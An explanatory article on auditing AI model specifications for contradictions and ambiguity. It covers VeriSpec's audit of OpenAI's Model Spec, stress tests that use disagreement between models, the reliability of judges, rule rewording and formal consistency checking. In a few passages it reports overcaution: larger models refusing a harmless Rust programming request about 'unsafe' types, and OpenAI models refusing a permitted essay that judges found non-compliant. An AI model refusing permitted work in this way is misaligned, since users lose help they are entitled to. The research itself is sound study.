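| One section at a time, extracted rules | Yes | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's units | No | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec's units (VeriSpec itself) | Yes | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 | $11.12 |

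Pasting the whole Model Spec into a chatbot and asking for contradictions produced no findings that survived review, though most people would probably start that way. Typically, the model flagged two passages that seemed to conflict and missed a nearby exception. In one report, it described a contradiction between the permission to transform a user's text and the bans on certain content, although the passage on transformation explicitly covers that case.

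The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was the document's length or the lack of a required argument, because no method gave the model the whole document and also required a witness and the two arguments. That version would have been worth including, since it could take little compute to run.

When the language model read the document section by section, it found only the conflict about legal omissions, where both rules are in the same section. The other four conflicts are between rules in different parts of the document. A human reviewer who reads one section at a time, or a company that gives each section to a different expert, would have the same difficulty finding them.

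The burden of proof reduced the number of reports from 221 to 13, which saves little in computing costs but considerable human time. If each reviewer needs ten minutes per report, two reviewers would together spend about 74 hours on 221 reports and a little over four hours on 13. The cost of $11.12 per conflict does not include this time.

Surprisingly, the method with 221 reports had fewer validated conflicts than the one with 13, although both used the same units. This may be chance, since so few conflicts were validated. Reviewers may also find a conflict easier to confirm when the report includes a witness. If so, some of the 218 rejected reports could have described real conflicts badly. Xie and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers knew which method had produced a report, or how often they disagreed at first.

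### The five conflicts

One of the five validated conflicts is at the system level and the other four are at the user level.

| Conflict | The two rules | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal omissions | Obey applicable law. Tell the user about anything left out for legal reasons. | A local law requires the model to omit something and forbids it to mention the omission |
| Broken code | Change nothing that the user did not ask to change. Code that somebody will run should typically have no syntax errors. | A user wants comments added to broken code and only the code back |
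| Output only | If a program will read the output, follow the instructions without comment. Point out false premises in a request. | A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" |
| Fiction | In answer to questions about fundamental human rights violations, state clearly that they are wrong. Help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view. | A user wants a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal |
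| Reassurance | Politeness is allowed, to avoid making worries about self-image worse. Do not flatter the user. | A mother describes putting her child at risk and asks the model to tell her she is not a bad mom |

Some of the five meet Xie and colleagues' definition of a conflict better than others.

The conflict over legal omissions is the clearest. It assumes that such a law exists, but this is realistic. English courts, for example, have granted "super-injunctions", which prohibit people from reporting that the injunction exists. One way to satisfy both rules might be a general notice that answers in a certain country can be incomplete, but a strict enough law would prohibit that too.

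In the case of the broken code, the word "typically" may allow an exception for a user who wants the code otherwise untouched. The model could then leave the error in place and mention it in one of the requested comments. But the rule on transformation comes from a section that tells the model to address the user's implied intent, and people who ask for comments on their code presumably want it to run, which favors fixing the error. These two readings lead to opposite responses, so the text does not determine what the model should do, even if this is not strictly a logical contradiction.

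The translation case has a weak witness. A request to translate a sentence doesn't assume that the sentence is true, so the rule about false premises may not apply. It is easy to construct a stronger witness, in which a developer's program sends a Spanish sentence with the instruction "Translate this French sentence into English, output only". This request falsely assumes that the sentence is French, so the model has to point out the error under one rule and must not comment under the other.

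The fiction case has a similar problem, because the rule on human rights violations covers *questions* about them, and a request for a monologue is not a question. A user could instead ask the model to play a slave owner from 1850 and then ask the character whether slavery is wrong, which is both a question and role-play. One could object that the question is addressed to the character, not the model, but the rules don't make this clear.

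The reassurance case does not meet the definition. One of the two rules only permits politeness. A response that leaves the reassurance out violates neither rule, since nobody breaks a permission by not using it. In the notation of the definition, if $Q_1$ is a permission, $Q_1(s,b)$ is true for every behaviour *b*, and so

$$\exists b.\,\big(Q_1(s,b) \land Q_2(s,b)\big) \quad\text{reduces to}\quad \exists b.\; Q_2(s,b)$$

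The two rules can then conflict only if the ban on flattery is impossible to obey by itself. The mistake probably comes from the extraction step, which treats permissions as rules with a required behaviour, although the definition does not cover permissions.

The context also seems to resolve this case. In March 2026, OpenAI used a very similar case to illustrate how the Model Spec deals with conflicts. The section on lying mentions a possible conflict with the advice to be warm, and explains that the model should be polite without telling white lies that amount to sycophancy. The model could be both polite and honest with the mother by acknowledging that she is worried about her child and then explaining what has to change.

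Still, a reviewer might want to know that one passage permits what another seems to forbid. The model could respond either way, and a reader can't tell from either passage alone which response OpenAI wants. This fault resembles a permission in an access policy that a prohibition partly cancels. It differs from a conflict, and a tool would be more useful if it reported the two separately.

The headline figures depend on these judgements. Without the reassurance case, VeriSpec's precision would drop from 38.5% to 31%, and the cost per conflict would rise to $13.91. Rejecting the two cases with weak witnesses as well would leave only two of the 13 reports, at $27.81 each. A new comparison with the other methods would require the same scrutiny of their validated reports. Whatever the exact figures, VeriSpec's main achievement is reducing the Model Spec to 13 short arguments that a person can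 evaluate in an afternoon. At least one of them identifies a contradiction that OpenAI's reviewers had left in the published document.

### Conflicts that the method can miss

VeriSpec searches for conflicts between two rules, so it would miss any that need three. It also doesn't look for gaps or redundant rules.

Comparing only rules at the same level is reasonable for finding contradictions. But finding user-level rules that can never apply because of a root-level rule would require a different search, like the one for dead permissions in access policies.

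Even within a level, the checker was given only some of the pairs of rules. Half of the 32 units contain at most 16 rules, and none contains more than 26. These sizes imply that at most about 7,100 of the 27,589 same-level pairs, roughly a quarter, were ever in the same unit. Grouping rules by topic is meant to put the pairs most likely to interact in the same unit, and it is certainly better than grouping them at random. But pairs with no obvious connection are the ones that human reviewers miss too, so checking the other three-quarters would be especially useful.

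The checker is also inconsistent. Its five runs produced 17 reports, which Xie and colleagues reduced to 13 by removing duplicates. At least nine of the 13 therefore came up only once, although the checker had read the same rules at least five times. Xie and colleagues describe the number of candidates as levelling off at the fifth run, but there was no sixth run to confirm this. Since most findings appeared only once, more runs would probably produce new ones.

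They did not measure recall, so we don't know whether the August edition contained six conflicts or sixty. They could have measured it by writing some conflicting rules, inserting them into the document and counting how many VeriSpec found.

None of the root-level or guideline-level reports survived review. OpenAI may have written its most important rules with more care, but the explanation may be simpler. Any conflict between root-level rules is technically resolved by a tie-breaker under which the model does nothing, and guidelines are so easily overridden that some response nearly always satisfies whatever is left of them. The tie-breaker may conceal a problem. If one hard rule required the model to act in an emergency and another forbade the only useful action, doing nothing would technically resolve the conflict, but somebody could still get hurt.

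### Changes to the Model Spec since the audit

The Model Spec changes often enough that an audit can be out of date within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August edition that Xie and colleagues checked had just changed the guidance on false premises, the subject of one of the five conflicts. An edit like this is a good time to run a check, because someone editing the passage on false premises is unlikely to reread the one on output for programs.

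Xie and colleagues reported all five conflicts to OpenAI. They write that the developers responded positively and started internal discussions, which is encouraging but not a fix. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a substantially revised edition. A copy of the company's note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of software announcements, lists these changes among others:

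- The document now has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.
- It has new guidance on context, memory, personalization and human oversight.
- Most of the detailed guidance on style is gone.
- Some default behaviours have changed.

The note does not mention any of the five conflicts. Removing the style guidance probably did little to resolve them, because OpenAI keeps style mostly at the guideline level, and none of the five conflicts was at that level. The rules on objectivity, which matter for the fiction case, remain at least in part. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from a guess about what they want to hear.

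The revision also creates new pairs to check. It moved the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the root level to the user level. In August, the principle outranked every user-level rule, so VeriSpec never compared it with them. Now they have equal authority and could conflict. For example, an agent might have to delete a file as part of a task while its output goes straight to another program. It should disclose the deletion, since it can't be undone, but under the rule on output for programs, if it is still in force, it should respond without comment. The August ranking would have favoured disclosure, but the October ranking doesn't settle the conflict. The new text may well resolve it elsewhere, but that still needs to be checked.

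Faithfulness to intent could make conflicts harder to detect. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes it as the foundation of the new edition, under which models should understand what people intend and value, not just follow their instructions literally. This helps with the broken code, because the model can consider whether the user plans to run it, but not with the legal omissions, where it is unclear what OpenAI itself wants. A checker that accepts "the model should work out what everyone intends" as context could use it to dismiss nearly any conflict, even if nobody has decided what the right response is.

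### When a tension is a defect

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi says the five new values frequently conflict, but he does not treat this as a mistake. He says the document is necessarily about trade-offs, and he finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

OpenAI takes a similar view of part of the Model Spec. For side effects, it lists several considerations, such as preferring reversible actions and avoiding bad surprises, and tells the model to balance them against finishing the task quickly. It doesn't claim that a mechanical rule could do this. It also compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation and rulings, and it doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

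Anthropic goes further by accepting that Claude's Constitution may be contradictory in places and relying more on the model's judgement than on rules. On this view, a model that understands why flattery is harmful and why people sometimes need comfort will respond well to the worried mother. Another sentence in the document would add little, and a long list of exceptions might teach the model to look for a matching rule instead of thinking about the person.

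This argument is good for values and considerations but weaker for rules that each require a specific behaviour. Two considerations can't conflict in the sense that Xie and colleagues define, because a response can give weight to both. In an example from the new edition, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model's only information about a peanut allergy comes from an old email. Ignoring the allergy could be dangerous, and telling the restaurant about it without permission would disclose something private. The model should mention the earlier order and ask whether to add a note, which respects both safety and privacy. But if the law requires silence and the Model Spec requires a notice, no response can comply with both.

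OpenAI also holds itself to a stricter standard than the defence of trade-offs would suggest. It wants the rules to be fully consistent, and it wants their authors to name potential conflicts where practical and explain how to resolve them. It says that, apart from judgement calls at the margins, a reader should be able to write a response to a realistic prompt that another reader will recognize as clearly following or breaking the rules. By that standard, the broken-code case shows a small defect in the spec, because one reader would accept the corrected code and another would call it a violation, and both could cite the text.

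Worked examples are one of OpenAI's main tools for such cases, since each is supposed to take a clear stance on a difficult conflict. thezvi complains that many of the new ones have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do when a case is difficult. He considers the pad thai order poorly chosen because few people with a peanut allergy would order a dish that normally contains peanuts. If he is right, the examples will resolve fewer conflicts than their number suggests. Each witness in VeriSpec's reports is a hard case that could be used as a better example.

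A tool like VeriSpec would probably produce fewer reports for a document that relies on judgement, and a company might be tempted to present this as a sign of quality. Xie and colleagues think their method would also work on Claude's Constitution, but they did not try it. If the tool found little there, one reason could be that the text contains fewer definite commitments, which leaves less room for contradictions but also gives fewer definite answers about what the model will do. Xie and colleagues deliberately ignore models' actual behaviour, because it can differ from the document for reasons unrelated to the text. But when a passage leaves the decision to the model, the model's behaviour may be the only thing left to examine.

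Rules can also be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under the October edition, the model should check first, and should order the cake if the user explicitly takes back the earlier instruction. This settles the conflict, so a checker would report nothing. thezvi thinks users should be able to make such instructions harder to take back, which is a disagreement about what people are entitled to ask of the model.

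Consistency is also not enough to choose between repairs, as the mine pump example showed. OpenAI could resolve the conflict over legal omissions by adding "where the law allows" to the rule on notices. The model would then leave things out without telling the user in the countries where the government least wants people to know. Alternatively, the model could decline to answer when it can't disclose an omission. This would avoid misleading users, but they would lose the rest of the answer.

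## Model specifications tested through disagreement between models

If a company trains several models on the same rules and they behave very differently, the rules may be vague or contradictory. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to look for faults in the OpenAI Model Spec. They gave twelve models requests that set one value against another and looked at where the answers diverged, whereas VeriSpec compares the rules with one another. Three of the five authors were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The team says it chose OpenAI's document because it was the only detailed model spec then publicly available.

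### Requests that pull in two directions

The requests started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users, such as "national sovereignty" and "diplomatic cooperation". The researchers then took four steps:

1. Draw 150,000 random pairs of values, about 3% of the 5.5 million possible pairs.
2. For each pair, have a language model write a user's request that forces a trade-off between the two values.
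3. Have a model write two more versions, in which the user leans strongly towards one value or the other.
4. Discard refusals and incomplete results.

This left more than 410,000 requests. In one of them, a user has to present to the board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The two values behind it are task adherence and business optimization.

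The discarded requests were disproportionately about dangerous subjects, because the models writing them often refused to write about such subjects. The test therefore contains few requests involving genuine biological and chemical risks, where a mistake in a model spec could do the most harm.

### A disagreement score by hand

To compare the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of seven sample answers for each of the two values in a request. Each scale runs from 0 (completely opposes the value) to 6 (completely favours it). Claude then matched each model's answer to a point on both scales. Zhang and colleagues used sample answers because models often give unreliable scores when asked directly for a number.

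The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores, for whichever value divides the models more. If $r_i^{v}$ is the score of model *i* on value *v*, the disagreement on request *x* among a group of models *M* is

$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

One request, for example, asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. This sets social equity against business effectiveness. Suppose five models get these invented scores:

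| Value | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social equity | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Business effectiveness | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

For social equity, the scores differ from the mean by 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2. The squares add up to 16, a fifth of that is 3.2, and the square root is 1.79. The same calculation for business effectiveness gives 0.63, so the disagreement score is 1.79.

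Zhang and colleagues treat 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Reaching that level requires two models to be at least three points apart, which is the distance from neutral to either extreme. One outlier can be enough, since the disagreement is 1.66 if eleven models score 0 and the twelfth scores 6.

The models' responses diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 sufficiently distinct requests. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 26,295 requests on which responses from the five OpenAI models among the twelve differed strongly.

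### When all five models fail

The researchers then tested whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with the Model Spec. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole spec, a request and one answer, then labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
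|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The five OpenAI models all broke the spec on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. The researchers argue that five very different answers cover many of the possible strategies, so if all of them break the spec, the spec probably has a problem.

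The increase is weaker evidence of contradictions than it seems. At least one model failed on 239 of the 1,000 random requests, and all five failed on 11 of those, or 4.6%. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models, at least one model failed on 821, and all five failed on 51 of those, or 6.2%. A difference that small could easily be chance. The models failed far more often on the requests that divided them, but when one failed, the other four were only slightly more likely to all fail too than on random requests. Contradictory rules could produce this pattern, but so could requests that are hard to answer well.

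Rules conflict on a request when no possible answer would comply with them all, so one compliant answer shows that there is no conflict, but five failures don't prove that there is one. On 94.9% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models, at least one model passed, so if the judges were right, the rules could be followed in nearly all of these cases.

### How far the judges agreed

The judges often disagreed about what complies. Zhang and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. If *P* is the average agreement between two judges and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

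$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, an average of about 40%. Two judges who each flagged 40% of answers at random would both flag an answer 16% of the time and both pass it 36% of the time, so they would agree on 52% of answers. The models agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% or 76.8% of answers, depending on the pair, an average of 72.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.722 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

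These figures also imply that all three judges agreed on only about 58% of answers. The other 42% were decided two to one, so one judge switching sides could have reversed the verdict. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, rather than a majority, the share of requests on which all five models fail at high disagreement rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models under test.

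Some disagreements between judges show which words are unclear. In one case, a parent wants a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the model supplies one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices accuracy. The Model Spec's editors could settle this by stating whether the rules on factual accuracy cover omissions.

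In another case, a user asks a model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declines. Gemini accepted the refusal because the spec allows the model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude objected because the spec lets users have their own text transformed. Zhang and colleagues say they verified that most disagreements come from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness, but they don't give a number.

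### Contradictions illustrated but not counted

In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Zhang and colleagues say the experiments uncovered "thousands of cases" of contradiction or ambiguity. The paper illustrates the kinds of problem with a handful of requests but does not report how many contradictions a person confirmed. Thousands of flagged requests would be plausible, since 1.1% of 410,000 is about 4,500, but hundreds of these could involve the same two principles. Human review would probably also greatly reduce the number, as it did with VeriSpec's reports.

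The paper's main example of a contradiction might not count as one under such a review. In the example, a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. According to Zhang and colleagues, answering breaks the safety rules, and refusing breaks the principle of assuming the best intentions. But a model could treat the user as a genuine researcher, explain the general science and leave out the dangerous details. Zhang and colleagues also say that the spec doesn't list the risks in question, which would make the fault a gap rather than a contradiction.

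The example of different prices for rich and poor regions has a similar weakness. One answer favoured social equity, another favoured the market, and both broke the rules against taking sides. Zhang and colleagues reply that an ethical question like this may have no truly neutral position. They may be right, but an answer that set out both considerations would comply much more closely than either model's did.

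### Other reasons for models to disagree

Some of the disagreements have causes other than the specification's text. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology, while Claude 4 Sonnet did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus. In another case, larger models refused a harmless programming request about "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the language Rust, but the smaller models handled it correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in specifications may not be the only cause of the differences.

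Even models from one company may have learned from different texts. Xie and colleagues point out that OpenAI updates its models and the Model Spec on separate schedules, and that it is unknown which version each model learned from. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "north star" and says it is still bringing its systems closer to the spec.

Other researchers attribute the same kind of failure to the model. *SpecEval* uses a company's own judge models to test whether its models satisfy its specification. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes an audit that breaks Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. Both take the specification as given, although a failure alone does not show whether the model or the text is at fault.

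Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that the Model Spec placed on it, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of the hard constraints in Anthropic's document. Because the rules differ, these figures don't show whether GPT-4o is worse at following rules or the Model Spec is harder to follow. After adjusting for the difficulty of each document, they found no clear sign that models do better on their own company's specification. The main judge was a Claude model, which might have favoured other Claude models. When models from two other companies judged the same answers, the overall ranking stayed the same, although one model's score varied by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute failure rates.

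A search for disagreement alone can also miss faults that cause none. It would have missed a case in which all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that all five broke the spec. Zhang and colleagues see a tension here between factual accuracy and the principle that the model should present any point of view on request.

Models can also agree on one reading of a rule because they share a habit. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. Depending on the prompt, it confidently answered yes or no, without mentioning that the word is open to interpretation. Several models that share this habit of picking one reading could make an unclear rule look clear, just as repeated translations by one model can.

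### Changing the rule while keeping the models

Changing the text while using the same models can isolate the text's effect. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) does this with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. Five open-source models first judged whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The paper measures disagreement as the entropy of the verdicts, the same statistic that Kiro uses for translations. It is 0 bits if all five judges agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

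For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85%. Few conversations have much to do with humanity's benefit, so the judges may have disagreed mainly about whether the rule applied. Stating clearly when the rule applies might have removed much of this disagreement.

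He and colleagues then looked for better wordings. They simulated twelve interpreters by giving one model twelve different principles of legal interpretation, such as reading words narrowly or reading them in light of their purpose. A smaller model proposed ten new versions of a rule, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. In a second method, they trained the smaller model to propose wordings that increased agreement while changing as little text as possible. The table shows three of the five rules they revised, with the average entropy over 5,000 new conversations.

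| Original rule: the response must | Entropy | Revised rule: the response must | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, independence and property rights | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

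Since the interpreters stayed the same, the change in wording must have caused the drop in disagreement. But the first two revisions reduce disagreement by requiring less. Interpreters can disagree about whether a pancake recipe satisfies the original rule, since it does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture. A neutral description of slavery would also satisfy the revised rule, although whoever wrote the original rule may have wanted the model to condemn slavery.

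He and colleagues recognise this as a change in meaning, although their discussion swaps the original and revised versions. Most of their seven human annotators saw no substantial shift. Rewarding small edits offers limited protection against such changes, because adding "not" is a small edit. The same twelve simulated interpreters guided the revisions and measured the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether other models, or people, would agree more about the new rules.

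A developer can also leave the rule unchanged and specify how to interpret it. He et al. tested each of the twelve legal principles by telling all five judge models to follow it. On the five rules that had divided the judges most, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges were given no principle. However, the best principle differed from rule to rule, and narrow and broad readings can lead to opposite verdicts, so someone still has to decide which reading the rule's authors intended.

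### Disagreement and silence

Interpreters can differ about what a rule means, or they can all find that it doesn't address a case. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure called DELTA that separates the two. It asks each rater whether a rule permits a case and, separately, whether the rule prohibits it. A rater who answers yes and then no gets a score of 1, one who answers no and then yes gets 0, and one who answers no to both gets 0.5. If $\bar{x}$ is the average score, the disagreement on the case is

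$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1 - \bar{x})$$

Suppose four raters consider the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework".

| Case | Scores | Disagreement | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student has AI correct the spelling in an essay | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | The raters read the rule differently |
| A student has AI quiz her on the course material | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | No rater thinks the rule addresses the case |

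The first case needs a clearer definition of "use", and the second is a gap that the school may have left on purpose. Both get the maximum score, but the formula splits exactly into one part for uncertainty within each rater and another for differences between raters, so an editor can see which repair to consider. A test that checks only whether an answer complies would mix the two problems.

Dong and colleagues compared simulated raters with people on 20 university speech policies. For the human ratings, 30 Americans judged each policy on 20 real controversies. The two rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48, so simulated raters can help choose which rules people should examine first but can't replace asking them. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. Judgements on specific cases are better evidence than a general impression of the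 text, which is also why VeriSpec requires a witness.

Even clear principles may not settle how to combine them. Suppose a constitution tells a model to be honest, kind and brief. Honesty favours answer A, while kindness and brevity favour answer B. A majority vote selects B, but a ranking with honesty at the top selects A. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test for this problem that keeps the principles fixed and compares ways of applying them, including votes, rankings and a language model that reads the whole text. Dong and colleagues report that different methods applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. The decision therefore depends on the method as well as the constitution, though the disagreement does not make any of the methods wrong.

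### Faults that a reader of the text could miss

Zhang and colleagues' stress test can find problems that a comparison of rules cannot, such as requests that no rule covers. VeriSpec cannot find these requests because it starts from what OpenAI wrote. The stress test can come across them because it starts from thousands of values, most of them more specific than anything in the Model Spec. It also isn't restricted to pairs of rules at the same level of authority, since each judge reads the whole document and can object on any grounds.

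Disagreement between models can also show how much freedom a rule leaves in practice. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused, and the judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues see this as a lack of detail in the spec. OpenAI may be content to allow both kinds of answer, but a reviewer can learn from the comparison that the rule leaves this choice open, which is not obvious from the rule itself.

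Before treating a request on which all five models failed as evidence of a contradiction, a reviewer has to try to write a response that satisfies every rule the judges cited. If this is possible, the models or the judges are at fault. If the rules exclude every response the reviewer can think of, the request is a good candidate for a witness to the contradiction, and OpenAI can check it against the specification's text.

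## How far a clean report can be trusted

When a checker finds no faults, it is tempting to conclude that the specification is sound. That conclusion depends on three claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true:

- The formulas are consistent.
- The formulas mean the same as the text.
- The text describes what its authors want.

A solver can settle only the claim that the formulas are consistent. Suppose the chatbot's developer tries to remove the conflict between the two length rules, which limit summaries to 100 words and require at least 120 words about medication. The solver gives the same clean result after any of these changes:

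| Change | Solver's result | What happens to a summary of the painkiller leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| The developer exempts medication from the summary limit | No conflict | It has at least 120 words, as intended |
| The developer leaves the text alone but types 12 instead of 120 in the formula | No conflict | No answer obeys the text |
| The developer lowers the minimum for medication to 80 words | No conflict | It has 80 to 100 words, perhaps too few for dosage and warnings |

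The mistyped formula no longer matches the text. The formula with the lower minimum matches it, but the new text may not be what the developer wants.

### How hard it is to establish consistency

Consistency is much harder to establish in some logics than in others. Computer scientists grade a problem's difficulty by how fast the time or memory needed to solve it can grow as the input gets longer. In the table, linear temporal logic (LTL) has the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" but no time limits.

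| Rules written in | Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false variables | Can all the rules hold at once? | NP-complete |
| LTL | Does any run obey all the rules? | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | Can a system obey the rules whatever its environment does? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order logic | Can all the rules hold at once? | Undecidable |
| Prose | Do any rules conflict? | Not defined, because prose has no agreed formal meaning |

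A problem is in NP if a correct solution is quick to check, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Deciding whether a formula with true-or-false variables can be made true is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every such formula, and most researchers think none exists. A clean report is often harder to verify than a reported conflict. If two rows of a decision table overlap, the solver returns an input that the reviewer can check by hand, but a clean report has no such example. Some solvers write out a proof for a separate program to verify, though the proof can be enormous.

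PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. In LTL, this is partly because a small set of short rules can describe a very long run. For example, a few dozen rules can describe a 30-digit binary counter that goes up by one at each step and sounds an alarm when every digit is 1. The alarm first sounds after more than a billion steps, so a search that looks 40 steps ahead would miss any conflict it triggers.

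The environment makes the question even harder. The goals for the mine pump are satisfiable, but no controller can guarantee both. To decide whether a controller exists, a tool has to find a response to everything the environment might do, without knowing what comes next. In the worst case, the time needed grows like $2^{2^n}$ for a specification of length *n*, which is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and a 309-digit number when *n* is 10. Mathematicians have proved that this problem has no fast method, whereas for NP-complete problems that is still an open question. This difficulty is one reason engineers use restricted forms such as GR(1).

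First-order logic can make statements about all objects of some kind, or about the existence of one. Consider a company with at least one employee and these rules:

- Every employee has a supervisor who is more senior.
- Anyone senior to your supervisor is also senior to you.
- Nobody is more senior than themselves.

The rules are consistent, but only a company with infinitely many employees can satisfy them. A program that looks for an example with one employee, then two, then three will never finish, and a program that looks for a contradiction will never find one. A person can see what is wrong here, but Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide consistency for every set of rules in first-order logic. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If the rules are consistent, it may run forever without producing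 a clean report.

A program can't check prose for conflicts exactly, because no formal definition of English settles what each rule means. For example, readers might disagree about whether "typically" allows an exception in the Model Spec's rule on working code. If a language-model critic reports no conflicts, it hasn't found any, but the specification may still contain some.

Most real rules are far from these worst cases. Amazon's policy checker, for example, is nearly always fast, although the problem it solves is PSPACE-complete. In practice, tools usually handle difficult checks by searching less. Bosch's tool tests timed requirements only in pairs. Before relying on a clean report, a reviewer should find out which combinations of rules the tool checked, how far ahead it searched and whether it finished.

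### Reading and writing temporal logic

Language models often mistranslate rules, so somebody has to check the formulas against the text. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people can do this. Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English and English sentences into LTL. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports later surveys of other groups, including specialists at a research symposium on temporal logic. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

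| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students on a later logic course, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 people from the symposium or recruited through it | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students who had only read a textbook chapter | 48% | 66% |

The groups did not all get the same questions, and the symposium group also answered questions about a version of LTL with finite runs, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. This is a reason to have a person check machine-written formulas, although even the researchers misread about one in seven.

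The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". Suppose an engineer wants a warning light to come on after any fault, and compare these two formulas:

$$\text{Intended: } \Box(\text{fault} \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \text{light}) \qquad\qquad \text{Written: } \text{fault} \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \text{light}$$

The second formula covers only a fault at the very first moment. If a background assumption says that the car starts without faults, the rule never applies and can't conflict with anything. A vacuity check would catch this, but without one, the mistake makes a clean report more likely.

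People also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "the light stays on until the driver presses reset" also requires the driver to press reset eventually. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud got this wrong when translating formulas into English. An engineer with the same misconception could write the rule with "until" and get a clean report that doesn't cover any run in which nobody presses reset.

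Sometimes the English was ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it is off now and comes on later. Greenman and colleagues did not treat the second reading as a misconception, but a reviewer would still have to find out which reading the author meant.

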